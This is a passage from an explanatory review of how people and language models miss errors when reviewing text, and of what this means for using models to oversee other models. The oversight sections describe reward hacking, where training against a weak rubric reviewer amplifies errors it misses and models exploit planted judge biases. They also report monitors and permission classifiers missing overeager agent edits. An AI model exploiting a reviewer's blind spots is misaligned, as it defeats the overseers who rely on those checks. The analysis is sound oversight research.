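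Many of the errors in Alharbi's test also took little expertise to find, because they contradicted other parts of the paper. Yet with the ordinary prompt, Qwen caught at most 3% of the altered numbers, and neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls where the tables show it rising. About half of the reviews written without access to the figures described those figures anyway. The models seem to have written what a review usually contains without checking it against the paper. Both are older open models, however, so Alharbi's rates are weak evidence about current ones.

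Xi and colleagues' test comes close to checking whether a model knows enough to recognize the errors it misses. GPT-5 wrote 265 of the planted errors and explained why each one undermined the paper's claim. When another copy of GPT-5 reviewed those papers, it located only 31% of the errors within ten guesses. Knowing enough to construct an error was evidently not enough to find it. The researchers had kept only the errors that GPT-5 missed on a first attempt, so the 31% doesn't measure how common such misses are. It is also easier to plant an error in an argument than to find one that someone else planted.

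The programming test is harder to interpret. Human experts rated 86.5% to 95.4% of the feedback from the six labeled models as valid, so those models understood most of the programs and a general lack of expertise is unlikely. But models probably gave bad feedback most often on the programs that confused them, and the same programs may have confused the judges. Jain and colleagues call the pattern an agreeableness bias, a term that describes the judges' verdicts but not whether they had noticed anything wrong.

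Missing knowledge better explains the missed citation errors in astrophysics, where reading the cited papers made a large difference. It may also explain some of the missed omissions, though a model could have learned what a psychology paper should disclose and still fail to check for it.

Expertise matters most when a reviewer has to judge quality rather than find a single error. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher had preferred. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest, while the other leading models did no better than chance. The proposals contained no planted errors, so a model could read both closely and still choose the wrong one.

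## Do people and models miss the same errors?

Few tests so far have given people and models the same material to review. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people and six models the same explanations of moral judgments about everyday scenes. Both groups had the most trouble noticing missing steps.

### One set of flawed explanations

Each item consisted of a picture, a short description of the situation, a model's step-by-step explanation and a verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The researchers started with sound explanations, left some of them alone and planted one error in each of the others:

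- For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- For a contradiction, they reversed a claim so that it conflicted with the rest of the explanation.
- For an invention, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

Two people checked 120 of the altered explanations. They confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of them and found that 97.5% still read coherently.

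Each participant read only one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. People reported an error in 39.4% of the explanations with an omission and 15.5% of the sound ones, so their sensitivity to omissions was

d′ = z(0.394) − z(0.155) = −0.27 − (−1.02) = 0.75

For contradictions, which they reported 69.0% of the time, d′ was about 1.5, or twice as high.

Park and colleagues also tested how much a model's results depend on the question by trying three prompts on a reviewer model, apparently GPT-5.2. The table shows how often people and the model reported an error, with d′ in brackets.

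| | Sound explanations | Omissions | Contradictions | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5% | 39.4% (0.75) | 69.0% (1.51) | 66.3% (1.44) |
| Model, same question as people | 20% | 31% (0.35) | 75% (1.52) | 82% (1.76) |
| Model, with definitions of the three errors | 20% | 79% (1.65) | 98% (2.90) | 99% (3.17) |
| Model, told to look for missing premises | 50% | 90% (1.28) | 82% (0.92) | 80% (0.84) |

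The first two rows give the fairest comparison. When the model got the same question as people, it detected contradictions about as well as they did, inventions somewhat better and omissions worse.

Giving the model definitions of the errors more than doubled its recall of omissions without raising its false alarm rate. Telling it to look for missing premises raised recall further, but the model then objected to half of the sound explanations, and its sensitivity to all three errors fell. The definitions were a clear improvement, so Park and colleagues' conclusion that targeted prompts raise recall but also false alarms holds for the prompt about missing premises but not for the definitions. Definitions might have helped people too, but the researchers didn't test this.

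All six models caught omissions least often, at 30% to 68%, compared with 70% to 94% for contradictions and 50% to 88% for inventions. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether these models got the general question or the definitions, so it is unclear how fairly their rates compare with people's. The six included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three small open models, and the best models of late 2026 might do better.

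### Would asking again help?

Park and colleagues also had a model judge 50 explanations of each kind, five times each. It caught every contradiction on every run and 95.6% of the inventions, but only 28.4% of the omissions. They call its detection of omissions unstable.

However, the model mostly missed the same omissions on each run. If every omission had a 28.4% chance of being caught on each run, the model should have caught 1 − 0.716⁵ = 81% of them at least once in five runs. It caught only 42% and missed the rest every time. Repeating the same question would therefore mainly help with omissions the model already tends to catch.

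Nobody knows whether people and the model miss the same individual omissions, because the study had 800 participants and 800 items, or about one reader per item. The answer affects how much it would help to combine them. People missed about 61% of omissions, and the model missed 69% when asked the same question. If their misses were unrelated, a person and a model together would miss about 42% of omissions. If the model missed everything that people missed, the pair would still miss about 61%.

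### Agreement and a confident tone

People's reports also depended on whether the verdict matched the scene's label, which showed whether most annotators considered the behavior acceptable. When it matched, people reported errors in 4% of the sound explanations and 31% of those with an omission. When it didn't, they reported errors in 27% and 48%. Recall was higher when the verdict didn't match, but people were worse at telling explanations with omissions from sound ones (d′ was 0.56, compared with 1.25 when it matched).

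People therefore seem to have treated a conclusion they disliked as a sign of bad reasoning. This is somewhat reasonable, because an argument for a wrong conclusion probably contains a mistake. Some of the 27% may have had a fair objection to an explanation that the researchers counted as sound.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. Hedged ones used words like "might" and "perhaps", and confident ones used words like "definitely" and "obvious". People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone hardly affected how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

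The effect of a confident tone was strongest for omissions, which suggests that it makes some errors harder to notice. But the averages seem to include the sound explanations, since people reported an error in about 58% of the flawed ones. A confident tone may therefore also have made people less willing to object in general. Park and colleagues did not break down the models' results by tone, so it is unknown whether confident wording affects reviewer models in the same way.

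People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read a sound explanation. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust ratings were 3.12 and 3.23, compared with 1.99 for people who caught an error.

### Why is a missing step harder to notice than a wrong one?

Suppose a writer explains a picture by saying that a woman is riding away on a bicycle while a man runs after her, and concludes that she has done something wrong. The writer has left out that the bicycle belongs to the man. Every sentence fits the picture, so a reader who checks them one by one will find nothing wrong. If the writer had also said that the bicycle was hers, the reader could have compared that claim with the conclusion. To notice the omission, the reader has to work out which step the conclusion depends on and then see that it is missing.

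Readers usually supply a missing step themselves. Park and colleagues point out that people accept an argument with an unstated premise when the premise seems too obvious to mention. This is usually sensible, because spelling out every step would be tedious. So some participants may have seen the gap and not considered it an error. Even the people who checked the sound explanations mostly disagreed about borderline omissions. The 39.4% may therefore partly reflect different standards for what an argument must state.

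Partial matching, the best account of the Moses illusion, suggests another reason omissions are hard to notice. A reader who compares carefully enough can tell Moses from Noah, but a deleted sentence leaves no features to compare. Similarly, a language model assigns a surprisal to every word in a text but not to a missing sentence. The words after the gap could be a little less expected, but smoothing the transition probably removes much of that signal.

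If this is right, a reviewer needs to compare the text with something outside it. That would explain why the definitions helped so much in Park and colleagues' test, and it also fits the omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test.

Park and colleagues add that omissions are the most common error in models' own explanations, which would make omissions especially serious, but their evidence is uncertain. A judge with the same definitions flagged 23% of GPT-5.2's explanations, but it had also flagged 20% of the sound explanations in the controlled test, so many of the errors it counted could be false alarms. However, two people checked a sample of the judge's labels for the six models and agreed with 92% of them.

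### Checking one's own work

Many writers believe their own mistakes are the hardest to find, perhaps because they know the text so well that they see what they meant to write. Daneman and Stainton (1993) tested this belief in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* by having people write texts and then proofread.

More recent evidence that people are worse at proofreading their own writing is weak. *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* describes two eye-tracking experiments. In one, people found errors in their own writing as well as in other people's. In the other, they first studied their own text until it was overly familiar, but the disadvantage was still small and not statistically significant. The kind of error mattered more, with people missing wrong words more often than misspellings. People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar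 problems, were better proofreaders, but measures of mental laziness did not predict who missed errors. The result for mental laziness is consistent with the small effect of payment on the Moses illusion.

For models, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the source of an error from its difficulty. Tsui placed the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. The blind spot is

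1 − P(right result | error in own answer) / P(right result | error in user's message)

For example, a model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors and 21% of those in its own answer has a blind spot of 1 − 0.21 / 0.60 = 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%, which means that they corrected about a third as many errors in their own answers as in the user's text, not that they missed 64.5% of their own errors.

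The models had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B recovered from only 4.5% of the errors in its own answers. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79%, and switching on its reasoning mode instead raised it to 89%. In general, reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training. Developers train ordinary models mostly on polished example answers, which rarely contain words like "wait" or "hmm", whereas the examples for reasoning models contain many. Training one small model on 5,306 examples, most of which included corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%.

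A model with this blind spot resembles someone who overlooks "Moses" despite knowing about Noah. But Tsui's main experiments don't show how a model handles its own mistakes, because the tester wrote the errors into its answer. When Tsui presented models' real errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They could therefore catch at least that share, but they missed most of their errors regardless of who seemed to have made them.

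The human and model tests also have little in common. The people looked for wrong words and misspellings, while the models mostly did arithmetic. Writers may overlook a typo because they remember the sentence they intended, but the behavior of Tsui's models depended on whether the error was in the user's turn or their own.

A reviewer could also favor its own work without overlooking a specific mistake. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The group's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A model would therefore be wrong to rate its own output on such tasks above human work that met the standard.

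A model might prefer its own reports because it wrote them, but a simpler explanation is that it prefers their style. Its training presumably favors that style, and the same training influences how it grades reports. It might rate another model's report just as highly if the style were similar. Comparing a model's ratings of its own work with its ratings of similar work by other models would help separate the two explanations.

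### Errors that experts had missed

Models have also found errors that human experts overlooked. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of them correctly.

*Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a post in which Raju recounts that the models, especially Astra, kept rejecting some of the experts' answers as wrong. The experts rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors in several cases. Correcting these raised Astra's score from the high eighties in percentage terms to 98% (49 out of 50), a gain of roughly five problems.

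*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six sets of physics problems that experts checked. Errors in the problem sets accounted for 63% of the apparent model mistakes they audited. In many cases, the model was right and the reference solution was wrong.

This is strong evidence that a model can be more reliable than an expert at physics calculations. It is weaker evidence about reading, because the models solved the problems themselves and the experts knew where to look once the answers disagreed. Someone who works out independently who took the animals on the Ark won't be misled by the name "Moses". Comparing answers also can't reveal a mistake that a model and an expert share, because their answers agree and nobody has a reason to check.

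In October 2026, the company Axiom Math had dozens of AI agents check a much longer text, the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the proof that the list is complete runs to about 15,000 pages by around 100 mathematicians. Over 24 days, the agents rewrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

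Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that this work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in Walter's 1986 proof fails for the group PSL₂(49). Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) notes that the theorem itself is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves it by a different route.

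### How much credit belongs to the proof checker?

Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, so an agent can't skim past a gap or silently fill it with something obvious. This makes an omission as visible as a contradiction, which explains how the project could expose missing conditions that generations of expert readers had overlooked.

The agents still had to translate the arguments, and someone had to decide whether a failed step was the mathematicians' mistake or a bad translation. Repairing the Unbalanced Group Theorem also required new mathematics. According to Huxiu, Axiom worked on this with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. The checker was probably the main reason the errors were impossible to overlook, while the agents and mathematicians diagnosed and repaired them. To measure how well the agents noticed errors by reading, one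 would have to count those they spotted before Lean rejected a step.

Without a checker, AI-written mathematics can contain ordinary slips. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 mostly missed small changes to formulas, including flipped signs, when it reviewed papers. Lean code doesn't guarantee correctness either, and Xena warns that people should run some tests before relying on Lean code written by an AI.

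### People and models side by side

There is fairly good evidence that people and models both miss omissions more often than contradictions. No comparable tests of models exist for most of the other influences on human readers.

| | People | Models | Comparable test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the impostor | Miss close impostors more often than distant ones | ChatGPT showed a small difference in the same direction in 2023, but it depended on two questions | Partly: same questions, but no knowledge check for the model |
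| Focus of the task | Catch more when the task or wording directs them to the error | Catch more when the prompt says what to check | None |
| Effort | Gain a little from extra time and hardly anything from payment | Longer reasoning helps a little with false claims but often hurts with nonsense questions | None |
| Confident tone | Report fewer errors, especially omissions | Reject fewer false claims when the user sounds sure; effect of a confident text unknown | None |
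| Omissions | Much harder than contradictions (d′ of 0.75 and 1.51) | Much harder than contradictions (d′ of 0.35 and 1.52 with the same question) | Yes, but only for types of error, not individual ones |
| Own work | Little or no disadvantage in two recent experiments | Large blind spot without reasoning, little or none with it | None |

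## What follows for using models to oversee other models?

Language models already check other models during development and everyday use. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes how they grade benchmark answers, filter the text that new models learn from, supply the reward signal in training and monitor the behavior of finished models. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AAAI, which runs a large AI conference, added an AI system to its reviewers for 2026, with mixed results.

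IBM uses reviewer models to check programs that other models write in COBOL, an old business programming language. *Beyond Blind Spots* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025), an account from inside the company, reports that these reviewers missed important errors even after staff had carefully tuned them and put them into production. For example, they missed that a program never checked whether a file had opened.

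Reviewers also monitor agents. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that replaces permission prompts with automated classifiers. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users approved 93% of the prompts and that the classifiers missed some overeager edits.

### A thousand outputs and one reviewer

Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain an error, and a reviewer checks them all. The reviewer catches 40% of the outputs with errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. These numbers are invented, but Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants had almost the same rates on distorted trivia questions (39% and 11%).

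| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Sound outputs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Of the 885 outputs that pass, 30 (3.4%) are flawed, compared with 5% of all outputs before the review, so a pass from this reviewer is only slightly reassuring. The flags are more useful, even though 95 of the 115 are false alarms. A person who reads the flagged outputs will find 20 flawed ones, whereas 115 outputs picked at random would contain about six.

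### Estimating the true error rate

The reviewer flagged 11.5% of the outputs, more than twice the true error rate. If its recall r and false alarm rate f are known, the true rate π can be worked out from the flagged share a. Flags come either from flawed outputs or from sound ones, so

a = rπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the formula already applied to the ordering agent, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

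π = (a − f) / (r − f) = (0.115 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.05

The estimate is right, but it depends heavily on the false alarm rate, f. It would be 8.1% if the tester believed f was 9%, and 1.7% if the tester believed f was 11%.

The estimate also varies by chance. In batches of 1,000 outputs, the flagged share has a standard error of about one percentage point. The formula divides this by r − f, which is 0.30 here, so the standard error of the estimated error rate is 3.4 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general result that the variance grows with 1/(r − f)². A person who checked 42 random outputs without making a mistake would estimate the error rate about as precisely as this reviewer does from all 1,000.

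The tester also needs outputs that people have labeled to estimate r and f. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when correcting a model's verdicts gives a more precise estimate than spending the same labeling budget on human evaluation alone. None of the judges they evaluated was accurate enough for that yet, though stronger ones came closer.

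The correction still works if the share of flawed outputs changes, provided that r and f stay the same, but they may differ when the tester compares two models. Suppose a second model also makes errors in 5% of its outputs, but they are subtler and the reviewer catches only 20% of them. The reviewer then flags 10.5% of the outputs, and the formula with the old recall of 40% gives an error rate of 1.7%. The second model appears to make about a third as many errors as the first because its errors are harder to detect.

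If the reviewer flags nothing, the formula gives −0.10 / 0.30, or −33%. That is impossible, so the assumed rates must be wrong. A reviewer with a 10% false alarm rate should flag about 100 of the 1,000 outputs even if they are all sound. If the reviewer never flags anything, like the release check on Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent, both its recall and its false alarm rate are zero, and the formula is undefined. A lack of flags is evidence that the outputs are sound only if a separate test has shown that the reviewer can catch errors. If it had a recall of 40% and never raised false alarms, no flags in 1,000 outputs would mean that probably fewer than 1% were flawed.

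### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer seems an obvious remedy. If each reviewer misses a share m of the errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss m × m. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

The correlation ρ is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same errors. The second term is the covariance of the two reviewers' misses. Gorbett and colleagues also give a more general form of it for reviewers with different error rates. If m is 60%, both reviewers miss 36% of the errors when their misses are unrelated and 48% when ρ is 0.5.

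The table shows what happens to the 1,000 outputs if a flag from either reviewer is enough. It assumes that both reviewers have the same rates and that their false alarms are as correlated as their misses.

| | One reviewer | Two, ρ = 0.5 | Two, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| False alarms | 95 | 138 | 181 |
| Flawed share of passed outputs | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.3% |

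The second reviewer adds about seven false alarms for each extra error it catches, whatever the value of ρ, compared with fewer than five for the first reviewer.

### Do different models miss different errors?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ for judges that picked the better of two responses. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Using models from different companies hardly reduced the correlation. Among the six leading models they tested, it was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

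Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate judges will all be marked wrong on the pairs where the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge erred independently on 3% of the pairs. The judges would appear to be right 92% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.6. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed ρ, but they report this for a group of much weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

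Leading models and small open ones shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. But the small models were right only 66% of the time. Adding five of them to the six leading models raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the 93.3% of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own.

Larger panels also bring less than their size suggests. Hossain and colleagues express this as the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

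n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their main panel had ten judges, using five small models with two prompts each. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated even with those of a different kind of judge built specifically to make decisions, and that combining the two kinds brought only small gains.

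Earlier research measured a related tendency, for models to give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. This rate can't be used as ρ in the formula because it leaves out the questions that only one model got wrong. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities grow.

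The same problem affects a single reviewer that shares errors with the model it checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether it helps to choose a reviewer from a different model family, using 15 open models that judged whether fixed claims were true. They used two kinds of linear probe to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

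The formula shows why the benefit is so small. In the worked example, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would catch about one more of the 50 errors, while lowering both reviewers' miss rate from 60% to 50% would catch about five more. A reviewer from a different family is therefore worth choosing if it is as good as the alternative, but not if it is noticeably worse.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They separately give two reviewers a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both reviewers accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared errors, but it misses every case in which both reviewers accept only the false claim.

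### Why training against a reviewer favors the errors it misses

Developers often train a model by having it write many answers, scoring them with a reviewer and making the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. An answer with an error that the reviewer overlooks scores as high as a sound one, so training does not correct the error. If the error also makes the answer look more complete, training reinforces it.

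Suppose the 50 errors in the worked example consist of 25 wrong numbers, of which the reviewer catches 20, and 25 invented sources, of which it catches none. After training, the model gets only five numbers wrong but still invents 25 sources. The reviewer now catches four of the 30 errors, so its recall has fallen from 40% to 13% even though the outputs have improved. Anyone who still used the old recall in the Rogan–Gladen formula would estimate an error rate of 0.3%, a tenth of the true 3%.

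Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed something similar in practice. They trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, with a reviewer that checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to recheck the criteria that the reviewer had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

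With GPT-4o-mini as the reviewer, the share of wrong credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker reviewer improved at first and then lost a quarter of its gains, while the model trained with the stronger reviewer kept improving.

The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The reviewer accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited content that the answer never stated, or matched too loosely, for instance by accepting a related concept in place of the right one. This last error resembles accepting Moses for Noah. The proportions hardly changed during training or between the two reviewers, so training mostly produced more of the errors that the reviewer already missed and didn't uncover new weaknesses.

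A strong reviewer doesn't help if the criteria leave something out. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), judges that saw no criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, even when GPT-OSS-120B had been the reviewer during training. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. The judges were also language models, so their preference doesn't prove that the answers had become worse.

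Models don't learn to exploit every weakness in a judge during training. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. The models in training learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A separate auditing agent, which didn't know the judge's bias, flagged all six affected runs. This suggests that developers should test the trained model with a reviewer that played no part in its training.

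### Hints from a program

Ordinary software can check for some errors that a reviewer model overlooks. Fandina and colleagues wrote a checker that searches COBOL programs for more than 30 known kinds of error, then added its findings to the reviewer model's prompt as hints. They tested the hints with four reviewer models on 100 programs containing planted errors. The models found 45% to 63% of the errors without hints and 48% to 74% with them.

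The benefit is less clear than it looks from these figures. The researchers didn't know how many errors there were, so they used the number found by the checker or the unaided reviewer as the total. This leaves out errors that both missed, which makes all the percentages too high. Simply combining the checker's list with the reviewer's original list would have scored 100% by this measure.

Joining the lists may be the better method. With hints, the reviewers repeated only about 45% to 70% of the problems they had found without them, perhaps because the hints drew their attention away from everything else. The experiment can't show how many false alarms the hints cause, since every program contained errors.

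When an ordinary program can make the decision, it may be best to let it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model found the planted flaw in a medical prediction model in 69 of 72 runs. A plain script found all 24 flaws, although it had the advantage of a list of established medical risk factors. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a language model prepared the context for a program that searches code for bugs. When the language model gave the final verdict instead, it removed no more false alarms and lost some confirmed bugs.

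Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had a similar experience with an agent that repeatedly failed to update the number of its skills in the documentation. Without an automatic check, the agent left outdated numbers in all three test runs. With a check that blocked the change and listed the outdated lines, it corrected every number in both runs that it completed.

### Asking about one fact at a time

A program can't easily tell whether a doctor's note leaves out something important. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They removed one fact from each of 293 notes and asked reviewer models to compare the notes with the transcripts. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt improvement under the same settings changed how often the reviewers objected, but hardly improved their ability to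 tell incomplete notes from complete ones.

Breaking the task into steps worked better. The reviewer first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks whether each one is in the note, so it has something specific to search for. The table compares two versions of this method with the best ordinary reviewer in the main experiment.

| | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | d′ |
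|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary reviewer | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| Same steps in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

This is among the best evidence for any of the remedies, because more errors were caught without a rise in false alarms. The researchers chose the flagging rules for the last two rows after the main run, but the separate checks did nearly as well on held-out notes (20.6% caught, with 2.1% false alarms).

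However, part of the gain could come from more reasoning, because the ordinary reviewers had to answer without any. When Fox and colleagues gave one of the ordinary prompts to a Gemini model that did reason, it flagged about 20% of the incomplete notes, with a false alarm rate of 1% to 4%. Even the best method missed most omissions. Both versions failed when another part of the note repeated the missing fact, and the thresholds for flagging a note had to be reset for real notes from commercial products.

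Human reviewers may need this help less. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-written messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, unlike the people in Park and colleagues' test of moral explanations. But the doctors caught only a quarter to a third of each kind of error.

### Checklists with a place for every fault

Zhang and colleagues haven't tested their proposal to add the missing categories to the ordering agent's review form, but *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tried many checklists on another task.

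In that task, an agent inspects an invented company's cloud systems and reports security weaknesses, and a reviewer model grades the report. When asked for an overall verdict, Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved every report that had missed a weakness, because the prompt included no question about completeness. When given six handwritten checks for each company, it caught every flawed report and passed 96% of the sound ones. However, the person who wrote the checks knew which flaws to expect.

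Nobody can list every fault in advance, so a checklist also needs an open question. One checklist included a question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the company's systems. With that question, the checklist caught every report that omitted a weakness the checklist's author hadn't anticipated. A language model asked to revise the checklist deleted the question as too vague, and the revised version caught between 8% and 25% of these omissions.

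Longer checklists aren't always better. The researchers also tested general checks on answers that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. An answer had to pass every check.

| | Unfaithful answers caught | Faithful answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 88.1% | 19.4% | 2.0 |
| Three checks | 92.5% | 22.5% | 2.2 |
| Ten checks | 95.0% | 58.8% | 1.4 |

Three checks helped slightly. Ten checks caught a few more unfaithful answers but rejected most of the faithful ones, partly because one check ruled out any conclusion that went beyond the sources. Compared with an overall verdict, ten checks would catch three or four more of the 50 errors in a batch like the worked example, but would also raise about 370 more false alarms.

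Even low rates of false rejection add up when an output has to pass every check. If each of ten checks independently rejects 5% of sound outputs, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of sound outputs pass all ten. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more detailed prompts can lead models to report errors in correct code.

A reviewer may also fail to treat the categories separately. Feuer and colleagues had four older models score answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. Most of the scores rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.93. For one model without reasoning, the five scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in its overall verdicts. Adding a safety category would do little if the reviewer just scored it from its general impression of the answer.

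A fixed checklist makes judges more consistent with one another. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests agents on unsolved biomedical questions, the correlation between judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82 when they all used the same checklist. But judges can agree and still be wrong, particularly if they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Training better critics

Developers could also train reviewers specifically to find errors, though the evidence that this helps is thin. Hossain and colleagues trained three small judges on about 200 pairs of responses. The judges' accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 62.0%, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly. We can infer almost nothing from so little training about what a serious effort could achieve.

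Accuracy may not be the right target. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a judge using a checklist was less accurate on a standard test than models built to score answers, but training with it produced better models.

A critic can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If it rejects a proof with a faulty third step because it misjudges the second, this still counts as a success when only the verdict is scored. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects in which experts marked or described the errors. Testers can therefore measure separately whether a critic rejects a flawed solution and whether it identifies the actual flaw. Rewarding critics for both would probably be better than rewarding the verdict alone, but the dataset is a way to test critics and doesn't show that such training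 works.

### Planting errors to measure recall

A company can estimate a reviewer's recall by planting known errors in the reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many it reports. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's test shows how misleading this estimate can be. He had Claude models search his own documentation for outdated statements, of which 47 were real and 20 were planted.

| | Planted errors found | Real errors found |
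|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 41% |

At least 93% of each run's findings were correct, but all three models found a much larger share of the planted errors than of the real ones. If Sonnet reported 25 real errors, a tester who assumed it had found 80% of them, as it did with the planted errors, would estimate a total of about 31, when there were really about 50. The true recall may be even lower, because an earlier search by a language model had already found 22 of the 47 real errors, and those 22 were presumably easier to find than average.

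The planted errors were often simple mismatches, such as a wrong schedule that another document contradicted, which the models always caught. But they missed two thirds of the planted errors in descriptions of what a script does. Planted errors should match the real ones in kind and difficulty to give a fair estimate. Running the same reviewer again does not replace a realistic test or a better reviewer. Three runs of Sonnet together found 64% of the real errors, but would have found 87% if their misses had been unrelated.

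Real outputs can also contain several errors. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported 93% of one kind of planted violation in records of trading decisions, but only 30% when the record contained a second defect. A test with one error per output can therefore overstate recall on outputs with several.

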